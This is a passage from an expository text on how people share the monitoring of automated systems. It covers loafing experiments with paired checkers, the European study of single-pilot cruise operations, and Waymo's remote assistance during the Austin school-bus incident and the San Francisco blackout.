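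The crew study did not measure how diligently each person monitored, so it could not separate loafing from shared trust in the machine. In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues addressed this by recording how often people checked an automated process when they believed they were working alone or with a partner. Those who thought they had a partner checked significantly less and had a higher risk of omission errors. But the study did not compare the combined performance of a pair with that of a single person, and two less careful people might still catch more than one person alone.

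Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, made that comparison. They had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. The participants did mental arithmetic to order supplies, opened and closed valves to replace coolant, and monitored an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings within a short time. All 144 of the system's diagnoses were correct, but the participants did not know this.

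Some participants worked alone. Others had a partner at a neighbouring workstation who monitored the same diagnoses, and they knew the experimenters would evaluate only the pair's joint result. Partitions kept the partners from seeing each other's workstations, and they were not allowed to talk.

| Who was monitoring | Average number of diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
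| A person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| The pair, counting a check by either partner | 125.00 | 87% |

The drop from 112 checks to 85 was statistically significant. The difference between 112 and the pairs' 125 was not (p = 0.18), and Cymek and colleagues concluded that sharing had not made monitoring more reliable. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the pairs did 11 percent better and a study of this size could easily have failed to detect a real gain. Pairs were clearly ahead for roughly the first eight minutes, but most of their advantage then disappeared as people working alone became more thorough and those with partners became less so.

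The system in that experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment measured checking but not fault detection. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation sometimes failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. People who shared the task but expected feedback afterwards on their own performance did about as well individually as people working alone, and their teams had an advantage over one person.

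Partners in these studies worked side by side, but many safety checks happen one after the other. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey had people check the quality of chemical products after someone else had checked them. Once the second checkers learned that the first person almost never made a mistake, they checked less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people checking alone.

### A robot as the first inspector

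In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first inspector with a robot. They analysed the results of 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record which parts each student looked at and for how long.

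The session lasted about 90 minutes, so much of the task's difficulty was staying attentive. One group worked alone. The other received images on which an industrial robot appeared to have already marked the defects, but the researchers had prepared the marks and the robot only moved a webcam over some boards. The marks were perfect in the first three of the four blocks of images, but five defects were left unmarked in the last block.

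The people working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, a miss rate of 15 percent, while those working after the robot found 3.30, a miss rate of 34 percent. Yet both groups uncovered around 90 percent of the area of the boards, spent about as long on each board, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the second group kept looking but took in less of what they saw, which is difficult to detect with any measure of behaviour. The crash-test study of supervised cars described earlier, in which drivers hit an object while looking at it, is consistent with this explanation.

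The evidence for the drop is not strong. It is based on five defects per person, and the published p-value of 0.029 is consistent with a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07. But the drop is in the same direction as in the earlier experiments with human partners, which makes a chance result less likely.

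The second inspection still helped, despite the loss of attention. The robot missed five of the 96 defects, and a person checking after it caught about 3.3 of those, down from about 4.2 without loafing. That left about 1.7 defects undetected, assuming the person did not remove correct marks. People working alone missed about 19. The pair did well because the robot was a much better inspector than the person.

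A single operator in a test car is in much the same position as the inspector working after the robot. The software has already examined the road and is acting on the result, and it has usually been right. In that sense, even a lone operator shares the watch with the software, and a second person becomes the third monitor.

### The chance that both watchers miss

The earlier example of two mammogram readers took the extremes, in which their misses were either unrelated or identical. Most pairs of watchers presumably fall somewhere in between. Let p be each watcher's miss rate and ρ the correlation between their misses, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means the watchers always miss the same hazards. The chance that both miss is then

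p² + ρp(1 − p).

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each watcher scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The product of the scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the chance of a joint miss. That average is p × p plus the covariance of the scores, which is zero if they are unrelated. The covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), so the covariance is ρp(1 − p).

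Suppose a watcher working alone misses 30 percent of hazards. The second row of the table assumes that sharing the job makes each person less careful and raises the miss rate to 45 percent.

| Each watcher's miss rate | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.5 | Both miss, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.195 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

If the two watchers' misses are independent and neither person's effort drops, the second watcher cuts the miss rate from 30 percent to 9. If their misses have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the pair misses 19.5 percent, which is still clearly better than one person. If effort falls as well, the pair misses 33 percent and is worse than a single watcher who feels responsible. With ρ at 0.5, the pair loses its advantage once each watcher alone would miss about 42 percent. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured ρ for two people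 in a test car.

The chemical-plant experiment allows a rough calculation if an unchecked diagnosis counts as a miss. People working alone left 22 percent of diagnoses unchecked, and people with partners each left 41 percent. If partners had skipped diagnoses independently of each other, both would have skipped the same one about 17 percent of the time, but they did so only 13 percent of the time. Their misses therefore overlapped slightly less than chance would predict, and the pairs' whole shortfall came from reduced effort. If each partner had checked as many diagnoses as a person working alone, and their misses had been independent, a pair would have checked about 137 diagnoses instead of 125.

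A real road would probably produce more overlap. All the diagnoses in that experiment were about equally easy to check, whereas a pedestrian in dark clothes at night is hard for everyone in the car to see. Two people on the same uneventful route also get bored at the same time, develop the same confidence in the software, and may be talking to each other when something happens.

Adding still more people is unlikely to help. In work on security at nuclear sites, Scott Sagan calculated what would happen if each additional person made everyone about 15 percent less reliable. According to Cymek and colleagues, he found that crews of two or three would still outperform one person, but larger crews would do worse than one person.

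### Accountability, blind checks and separate roles

The best-supported remedy is to hold each watcher accountable for their own performance. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore both the watchers' effort and the team's advantage. This remedy is also cheap, because an organisation can change how it evaluates people without hiring more of them.

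However, telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation went wrong. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply both check more and feel more responsible. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there, so an organisation cannot rely on watchers' reports of what they checked.

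Uber's experience suggests that rules and cameras don't make operators accountable unless someone is likely to notice a lapse. Its operators knew that phones were banned, and the cars already had cameras, but hardly anyone watched the recordings. The later system sounded a chime immediately and sent a report to a supervisor, which made lapses much more likely to be noticed. But it monitored only the driver's seat. The person in the passenger seat, whose backup watch was the shared task most exposed to loafing, had no comparable check.

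The circuit-board experiment also suggests that planting known faults and counting how many each person finds tests attention better than a gaze camera does. Doing this with pedestrians on a public road would be reckless, but Uber's training already used motorised dummies on a closed course. Repeating those tests unannounced, after operators had spent months with reliable software, would measure how well they still noticed hazards, which is what the company most needed to know.

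Another remedy is to hide the first checker's result from the second. In the circuit-board study, people who didn't see the robot's marks found more of the defects the robot had missed, and searched no longer. A factory could have the robot and the person inspect separately and then combine their findings, though someone would have to settle the disagreements. The same arrangement suits other decisions that leave a record, such as two people confirming a face match.

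Blind checks alone do not prevent loafing. The partners in the chemical-plant experiment could not see each other's checks, and they still did less because they knew someone else was checking. The people who did best in the circuit-board study believed the robot was working on different boards, so an inspector who knew the robot was checking the same boards might do less well, even without seeing its results. Blind checks probably need individual accountability too. They are also hard to arrange in a moving car, where both people look through the same windscreen and feel the same braking.

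Separate roles suit a car better. When one person alone is responsible for the road, as the driver was under Uber's post-crash arrangement, that person cannot assume the other is watching it and does not need to look away to type notes. But a strict division also removes the duplicate watch. A passenger responsible only for the notes will not reliably catch a pedestrian the driver has missed, and one who must also back up the driver can watch the road only when the notes allow.

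A company could resolve this by giving the passenger a narrower backup task, such as watching the driver for signs of distraction and calling a stop if any appear. Distraction lasts much longer than the approach of a hazard. In Tempe, the phone was in the console for the entire trip, so a passenger watching the driver would have had more than half an hour to notice it, compared with a few seconds to notice the pedestrian.

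## One pilot or two during an airliner's cruise

Airline pilots already share a watch and have separate roles. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, mostly through the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring talks to air traffic control and checks the other's work. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one of the two rest during part of the cruise, when there is least to do. In June 2025, a research consortium working for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that nobody could yet show that this would be as safe as keeping both at the controls.

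### Staffing the cockpit by workload

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls.

EASA's 2023 outline for new rules, *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, describes flights in which one pilot flies alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other rests. Both would be at the controls for busier phases, such as take-off and landing. Single-pilot operations, with only one pilot in the cockpit for the entire flight, are a more distant goal.

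One pilot is already sometimes alone at the controls. European guidance lets a tired pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, a practice called controlled rest, and recommends 20 minutes of recovery before that pilot takes control again. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), a segment with one pilot at the controls would be planned in advance and last 120 to 150 minutes. It could begin only if the autopilot was on and the pilots foresaw no failure, weather or airspace problem that would force them to end it early. The pilots would brief each other before one left to rest. If the work became too much for one person, the pilot flying would abort the segment and call the other back.

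This approach sets staffing by workload, much like rules for ships' lookouts that vary with traffic. Manufacturers argue that one pilot can manage a quiet cruise if the aircraft gives enough help. EASA's outline therefore limits eMCO to specially certified aircraft that reduce workload, handle more failures automatically and detect when a pilot is incapacitated. Airbus said in The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit* that new tools would help crews "to better organise their presence" during the cruise. The pilots might also be better rested for landing.

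Airlines are interested in having one pilot on duty during cruise partly because they might need fewer pilots on long flights. Two-pilot crews would probably have to work longer hours for that to happen. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found no sign that regulators intended to extend those hours, and so expected no economic benefit for now.

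According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022, and the first flights with one pilot in cruise could have come in 2027 or 2028. Airbus had once hoped to have a single pilot in the cockpit for most of a long flight by 2025, through Project Connect with the airline Cathay Pacific, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*.

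### What the second pilot adds

A second pilot has little to do during a normal cruise but can catch a mistake the first pilot misses. In one of the consortium's simulator experiments, a lone pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose to divert to an unsuitable airport. The crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the options together.

One example does not show how often a colleague catches a mistake, and the experiments on pairs of watchers suggest that a second person adds less than a full second check. But the two pilots have different roles, and they have time to discuss a decision such as where to land. A colleague probably helps more with that kind of decision than with spotting a hazard a second or two before impact.

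The second pilot can also take over if the first falls ill. In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) cite US accident records from 1980 to 1989. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation, all in single-pilot operations, and 32 people died. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time.

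The contrast is large, but charter aircraft differ from airliners in more than the number of pilots, and the figures do not include the hours flown. The figures are also more relevant to full single-pilot operations than to eMCO, which keeps a second pilot on board. Incapacitation is most dangerous near the ground, where eMCO would have both pilots at the controls.

Medical standards for pilots reflect the same reasoning. Aviation doctors often work to a "1% rule", which accepts up to a 1 percent chance that a pilot will be incapacitated in a given year. With 8,760 hours in a year, this is about one case per million hours. The risk is tolerable largely because a colleague can take over. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) therefore argues that eMCO would need a new way to assess medical risk.

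Complete medical incapacitation is rare, but partial impairment seems to be much more common. Of the roughly 6,300 pilots who answered the consortium's survey, 4,161 gave information about incapacitation or impairment. On average, they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and many of these cases were probably severe tiredness. Pilots who had seen an incident may also have been more likely to reply. The figure is too uncertain to use as a rate, but it suggests a safety system for lone pilots would have to handle drowsiness far more often than complete incapacitation.

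### The study and its simulators

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the consortium, which included the German Aerospace Centre. The researchers reviewed the scientific literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared how two pilots handle a range of situations today, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, with what would happen if one were resting. The conclusions are therefore mostly expert judgement informed by experiments.

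*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes nine days of tests in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In one scenario, a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires gradually became sicker, and the pilot flying had to decide when to call for help. In the other, two successive faults led to a double hydraulic failure. Half the crews began with each scenario, so that practice would not favour either one.

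The resting pilots did not sleep. A researcher took them to a briefing room or coffee bar and brought them back about two minutes after the pilot flying called. They then had to wait another 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions, to simulate recovery from sleep. So the experiment could show how separation affected a crew, but not how well a newly woken pilot performs.

Pilots who foresaw that the medical case would get worse and called early had a lower workload than those who waited. The hydraulic failure sometimes produced a high workload, though crews varied widely. The researchers concluded that a lone pilot could complete the recovery only with a working autopilot. They measured situation awareness by asking the pilots to rate their own, a method that Moens and colleagues found to be the weakest they reviewed. The researchers warned that they had too few participants for statistical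 conclusions.

The other experiment, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking. Pilots flying alone rated their workload at or below a comfortable, busy pace, which supports the manufacturers' view of the cruise. But they felt bored throughout, and 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the segment. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

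The low workload that makes a second pilot seem unnecessary can also make it hard for the remaining pilot to stay alert. A pilot alone for 150 minutes must constantly monitor an autopilot that rarely fails, for about five times as long as the half hour in which vigilance usually declines most. But the 80 percent figure does not show how much being alone contributed, because two pilots on the same night flight might also be tired. Many survey respondents said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so. The consortium's literature review found no good evidence on how a long period alone in the cockpit affects fatigue.

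### Why a resting pilot cannot help at once

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poorer thinking that follow waking. Rutten and colleagues report that it can last up to 35 minutes and assume that it fades exponentially, which means quickly at first and then more slowly. If I₀ is the impairment on waking, the impairment after t minutes is

I(t) = I₀ × e^(−t/τ),

where τ is a constant that sets the speed of recovery. Suppose that 95 percent of the impairment has gone after 35 minutes. Then τ is about 11.7 minutes, and the rest follows from the formula.

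| Minutes after waking | Share of the initial impairment left | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | Approximate return time in the A350 experiment |
| 15 | 28% | Waiting period in the A350 experiment |
| 20 | 18% | Recovery period after controlled rest |
| 35 | 5% | Longest duration that the consortium considered |

This example is deliberately pessimistic because it uses the upper limit of 35 minutes, and many pilots recover sooner. The percentages also do not measure the initial severity of the impairment. The consortium found that severity varies between people and situations in ways researchers do not yet understand.

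A driver in a level 3 car has to stay awake and may have ten seconds to respond. An airline crew usually has much more time, but the resting pilot may need all of it to wake up, become alert and learn what has happened during the past two hours. The pilot flying has to explain this while dealing with the original problem, so the workload may rise just after the resting pilot returns. Crews in the A320 experiment said they found it hard to work as a team again, though the researchers had not given them a procedure for the briefing.

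A fixed waiting period is hard to enforce. Most participants in the A350 experiment had difficulty following the 15-minute rule, and several called it unrealistic. A captain who returns to find an emergency is unlikely to sit in silence while a more junior colleague handles it alone. But letting pilots decide when they have recovered is unsafe, because people judge their own sleep inertia poorly and may think they are fit too soon.

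In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without a preceding eMCO segment, even though the resting pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. This is somewhat reassuring, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment did not test how a lone pilot would cope with the fire while the other was still waking up.

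If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask within that time. The consortium assumed that the aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself, which fits Bainbridge's rule that a machine must deal with failures that unfold within seconds. Pilots who sleep on long flights today face the same danger, but they leave two colleagues at the controls.

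Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, but a segment could last 150 minutes, and the pilot flying would have to stay seated with the belt fastened throughout. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the controls unattended or hand them to someone who might still be groggy.

### Substitutes for a colleague

In a 1971 experiment in which pilots simulated subtle incapacitation, their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. The consortium used the average as the standard that any replacement should meet. Its researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation:

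- Eye trackers can detect drowsiness from blinking and closed eyelids, but may be unreliable in some lighting or when a pilot wears sunglasses.
- Sensors attached to the body might measure more, but the researchers thought pilots would not accept them.
- Software could look for illogical inputs to the controls, but pilots make few inputs during a long cruise. An aircraft could ask the pilot to press a button from time to time, as some trains do, at the cost of false alarms and interruptions.
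- Cabin crew could visit the cockpit every 15 minutes. If incapacitation were equally likely at any moment between visits, they would discover it after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as the pilots in the experiment. They might also miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Matching a colleague's reaction time may be a stricter standard than the cruise requires. If the aircraft can fly itself safely for 15 minutes, taking several minutes to discover that the pilot has collapsed need not cause an accident. The delay matters much more if something else goes wrong in that time, or if an impaired pilot is still giving the aircraft instructions.

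Cross-checking was harder to replace. The researchers thought software could check predictable tasks, such as following a procedure after a failure, but not every decision. Pilots would have to check their other decisions themselves, and a pilot who has misunderstood a situation is likely to repeat the misunderstanding when checking. The consortium found no solution that matched a second pilot.

### Not shown to be as safe

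The final report concludes that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". On its project page, EASA limits the finding to current cockpit designs and to what the research could examine. Its five main concerns are fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checking, detecting incapacitation, and physical needs such as toilet breaks.

This is not proof that eMCO would cause more accidents. The A350 researchers set out to find hazards, not to estimate how often they would occur, and even a larger experiment could not have measured the risk of a rare accident. If n independent flights produce no accident, the highest accident probability p that is still consistent with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

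(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

After ten successful flights, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that accidents happen on fewer than one flight in a million, researchers would need about three million accident-free flights. Simulators can reveal that a procedure is bad, but showing that it is as good as the present one would require a broader safety argument.

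Manufacturers also did not give the consortium details of the systems they planned for briefings and for detecting incapacitation, so the researchers could not estimate how well these would work. The finding therefore applies more to flying alone in today's cockpit than to the aircraft that manufacturers want to build. It is still reasonable to count the missing details against the proposal, because passengers would bear the risk and the manufacturers are asking for permission.

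Some findings show that one pilot is worse than two in some respects if the aircraft and procedures stay the same. Removing the second pilot removes a check on errors and delays the discovery that the remaining pilot is incapacitated. But new automation might prevent other accidents, and better-rested pilots might make fewer mistakes on landing. Nobody has shown whether these gains would outweigh the losses.

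Regulators accept a single pilot in some small jets. Rutten and colleagues explain that EASA has certified the Cessna Citation 525 for one pilot, provided that specified equipment is installed and the cockpit layout stays the same. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration is open to a new single-pilot path for Citation jets and thinks extra training and aircraft modifications could warrant consideration. These cases do not settle whether one pilot is enough during an airliner's cruise, because airliners are more complex and can carry 10 to 100 times as many passengers.

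### The replies and the "smart cockpit"

EASA has left the question of single-pilot operations open until better technology exists. The title of AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) overstates that decision. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) is closer to EASA's position.

Pilots' unions oppose leaving one pilot on the flight deck during cruise. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions across Europe, said the concept was "not ready for takeoff" and was driven by commercial interests, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The US union ALPA wants at least two qualified and well-rested pilots on the flight deck at all times (Francis, 2025, in *RCO Update*), a demand that no new technology could satisfy.

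The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but the consortium's findings support many of the unions' practical objections. The findings give less support to the view that today's arrangement is ideal. Two pilots are not always well rested, and controlled rest already leaves one pilot on watch alone while the other rests.

Before the study, manufacturers were confident of reaching the required level of safety, according to EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, a flyer about the project. They can fairly respond to the study's finding by pointing out that the researchers took current cockpits as their reference, while eMCO depends on new ones. Rutten and colleagues note that manufacturers are already developing further systems to assist the pilot.

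EASA calls the new design a "smart cockpit". Before it reconsiders smaller crews, it wants three things:

- new functions that reduce the pilots' workload
- systems that monitor their performance and alertness and detect incapacitation
- a solution to security threats

Manufacturers must also show that these technologies improve safety in normal two-pilot flights. Testing them there first makes sense because the second pilot remains as protection while engineers find the faults. Airlines could also compare a monitoring system directly with the second pilot by recording whether it detected a drowsy pilot before the colleague did, how often it missed one and how often it gave a false alarm.

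Even if the technology does well with two pilots, researchers will still need to test it with one, because a pilot who is alone for two hours may behave differently and may rely more on a system when nobody else is there to question it. The first of these tests will need to be in simulators where the resting pilot has really been asleep.

EASA had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 before the study appeared, as *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, January 2025) reported. In late 2026, European airliners still need two pilots at the controls during the cruise. In its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025), EASA promises a fully revised safety plan towards the end of 2026, to apply from 2027. It is also preparing more specific requirements for artificial intelligence in the cockpit (Ryan, 2026, *EASA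 Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Manufacturers may therefore get rules for some of the new assistance well before they learn whether a lone pilot may rely on it.

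## Driverless taxis and the San Francisco blackout

Unlike a resting airline pilot, who has been on the flight from the start, the people who help driverless taxis usually know nothing about a trip until the car requests help, and a few seconds later they may be helping a different car. This spares them long periods of monitoring, which people do badly. But they must quickly make sense of an unfamiliar street, and the company needs enough of them to respond when many cars request help at once. Waymo, the largest American operator, did not have enough during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

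### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the people who answer these questions as remote assistants, who advise the car but do not steer, brake or accelerate it. When the car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a pool of assistants, and the company's system assigns it to a free assistant with the right training. The assistant views the car's camera footage, answers a question or suggests a path, and then returns to the pool. The software checks the advice against what its sensors detect and can reject it.

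Nobody watches the car between requests, but a company could still overload or tire its assistants. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives its assistants 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

Some of the assistants' work is trivial, such as checking whether a passenger has left a mess. Waymo reserves emergencies for a more experienced team in the United States. For example, the NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

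A few companies can move a car remotely as well as advise it. Tesla lets its staff drive a stranded car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, which makes them remote drivers while they do it. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but says it has used it only in training.

The arrangement's safety depends heavily on what the vehicle does if nobody answers its request for help. Aurora (2026) told the US Senate that its trucks would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. A taxi that has stopped in the middle of a junction to request help is in a much worse place to wait.

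### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote assistance worked. Waymo replied that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Roughly half of the assistants were in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half were in the Philippines.

None of the seven companies would say how often their vehicles need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the March report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo wrote that the raw number of requests is immaterial, because the car resolves the "vast majority" of them before an assistant answers, and that competitors could learn too much from the figures. Waymo does keep the figures, sorted by city and time of day, and uses them to plan staffing. Without them, nobody outside the company can work out the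 assistants' utilisation or judge whether 70 people are enough.

The companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes between the car and the assistant. Waymo gave a median of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported typically 100 to 140 milliseconds and 500 at worst, and Nuro reported 200. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to travel back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

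The senator's report treats these differences as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That finding matters for Tesla's remote drivers but much less for an assistant answering a question from a stationary car, and the report acknowledges that no research has set a dangerous latency for remote assistance. The longer delays come from waiting for a free assistant and from the time that person needs to understand the scene. Waymo said the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but an average over all hours includes many quiet ones, so it may understate the delays at busy times.

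Markey also criticised Waymo for using overseas assistants who hold a local driving licence but not an American one. He asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate the industry and promised legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). All seven companies had told him that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his report cites a case in Austin, Texas, that casts doubt on this.

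### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop signs extended from its side. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on a road like this one. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

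The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus during the stop. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer. Markey's report raises the possibility of outdated images or an assistant without an American licence. Neither seems especially likely, because the assistant worked in Michigan, where Waymo's median latency is 150 milliseconds. The assistant had not seen the bus pull up and had to judge from what the car sent, while a driver who had been on the street for the previous half minute would have had more information. Several drivers had already passed the bus, which may have made the scene look like ordinary traffic.

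The case also shows that the software is least able to reject an assistant's advice when the car most needs help. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the sensors detect the cyclist and the car can wait. But the car in Austin had requested help with something its software could not determine with confidence, so the software had little basis for overruling the answer.

One remedy would be to ask a second assistant whenever the first one's answer would release a car from a stop that the law may require. An assistant who wrongly says that the signals are on delays the car by a minute, but one who wrongly says that they are off may cause it to hit a child. The second assistant would have to answer without seeing the first one's reply, for the reasons found in the experiments on paired checking. The company would also need more people at busy times.

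Software can also cause these errors. Austin's school district had reported Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March 2026.

### Waymo's account of 20 December

A fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive, PG&E said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city.

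Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends an assistant a request to confirm that it may cross, then waits for an answer. Waymo told Markey that most requests resolve themselves, but these confirmation requests did not always do so. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, says the company introduced the check out of caution when its service was new.

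Waymo (2026) gave its account of the blackout in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's driverless taxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., told its cars to park or return to a depot, and resumed service the next day.

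The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition, which covers stops where a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo adds that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

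Those crossings show that the software could usually handle a dark signal, but they are a poor measure of the harm from the failures, because one stationary car can block a junction for everyone behind it. Waymo was also slow to release the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January that the company was withholding the figure, and a judge reprimanded Waymo for treating it as a trade secret.

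### The city's account

San Francisco officials described a longer and more harmful failure at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. In its filing, Waymo declined to speculate about what emergency crews had experienced. Soon after the blackout, a fire department spokesperson could not confirm the two blocked responses, according to Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, so the evidence for them comes from the city's later findings.

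The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. One of them spent 53 minutes on hold, the head of the emergency management department told the hearing, as The Voice of San Francisco reported. The surge that affected the cars had also affected the hotline, so the city could not easily tell the company which car was in an ambulance's way. Waymo's representatives apologised and took responsibility for the poor communication.

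The city and Waymo agree on some figures. The city counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which matches the share in Waymo's filing, and both say that emergency crews moved two of them. The transportation authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled taxis is the number of stops. At most 829 cars were in the area, and some stopped more than once.

The city and Waymo disagree about when the trouble began. The emergency management director said it started almost immediately, and a resident complained to the city about a stalled Waymo car at about 2:30 p.m. Waymo puts the surge at 5 p.m. They could both be right if individual cars got stuck in the afternoon and the assistants fell behind only in the evening. One passenger told Transport Topics that his car kept going through quieter streets and then stopped at a very busy dark junction.

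Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had problems. Waymo said at the hearing that it wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that PG&E's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, says Waymo stopped the service after the mayor demanded it, but Waymo's filing mentions only the conditions on the streets.

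A driverless car that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a pause in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, should not qualify. By that standard, the cars that waited in traffic during the blackout failed, even though they hit nothing. A car that pauses this way while it waits for help would arguably belong at level 3, where the system may still need a person.

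### A worked example of the queue

Nobody outside the companies can reconstruct the real queue, because the companies keep their request rates secret. A hypothetical example can still show how it might form. The example uses Waymo's February figures of 3,000 cars and 70 assistants, and all the other numbers are assumptions.

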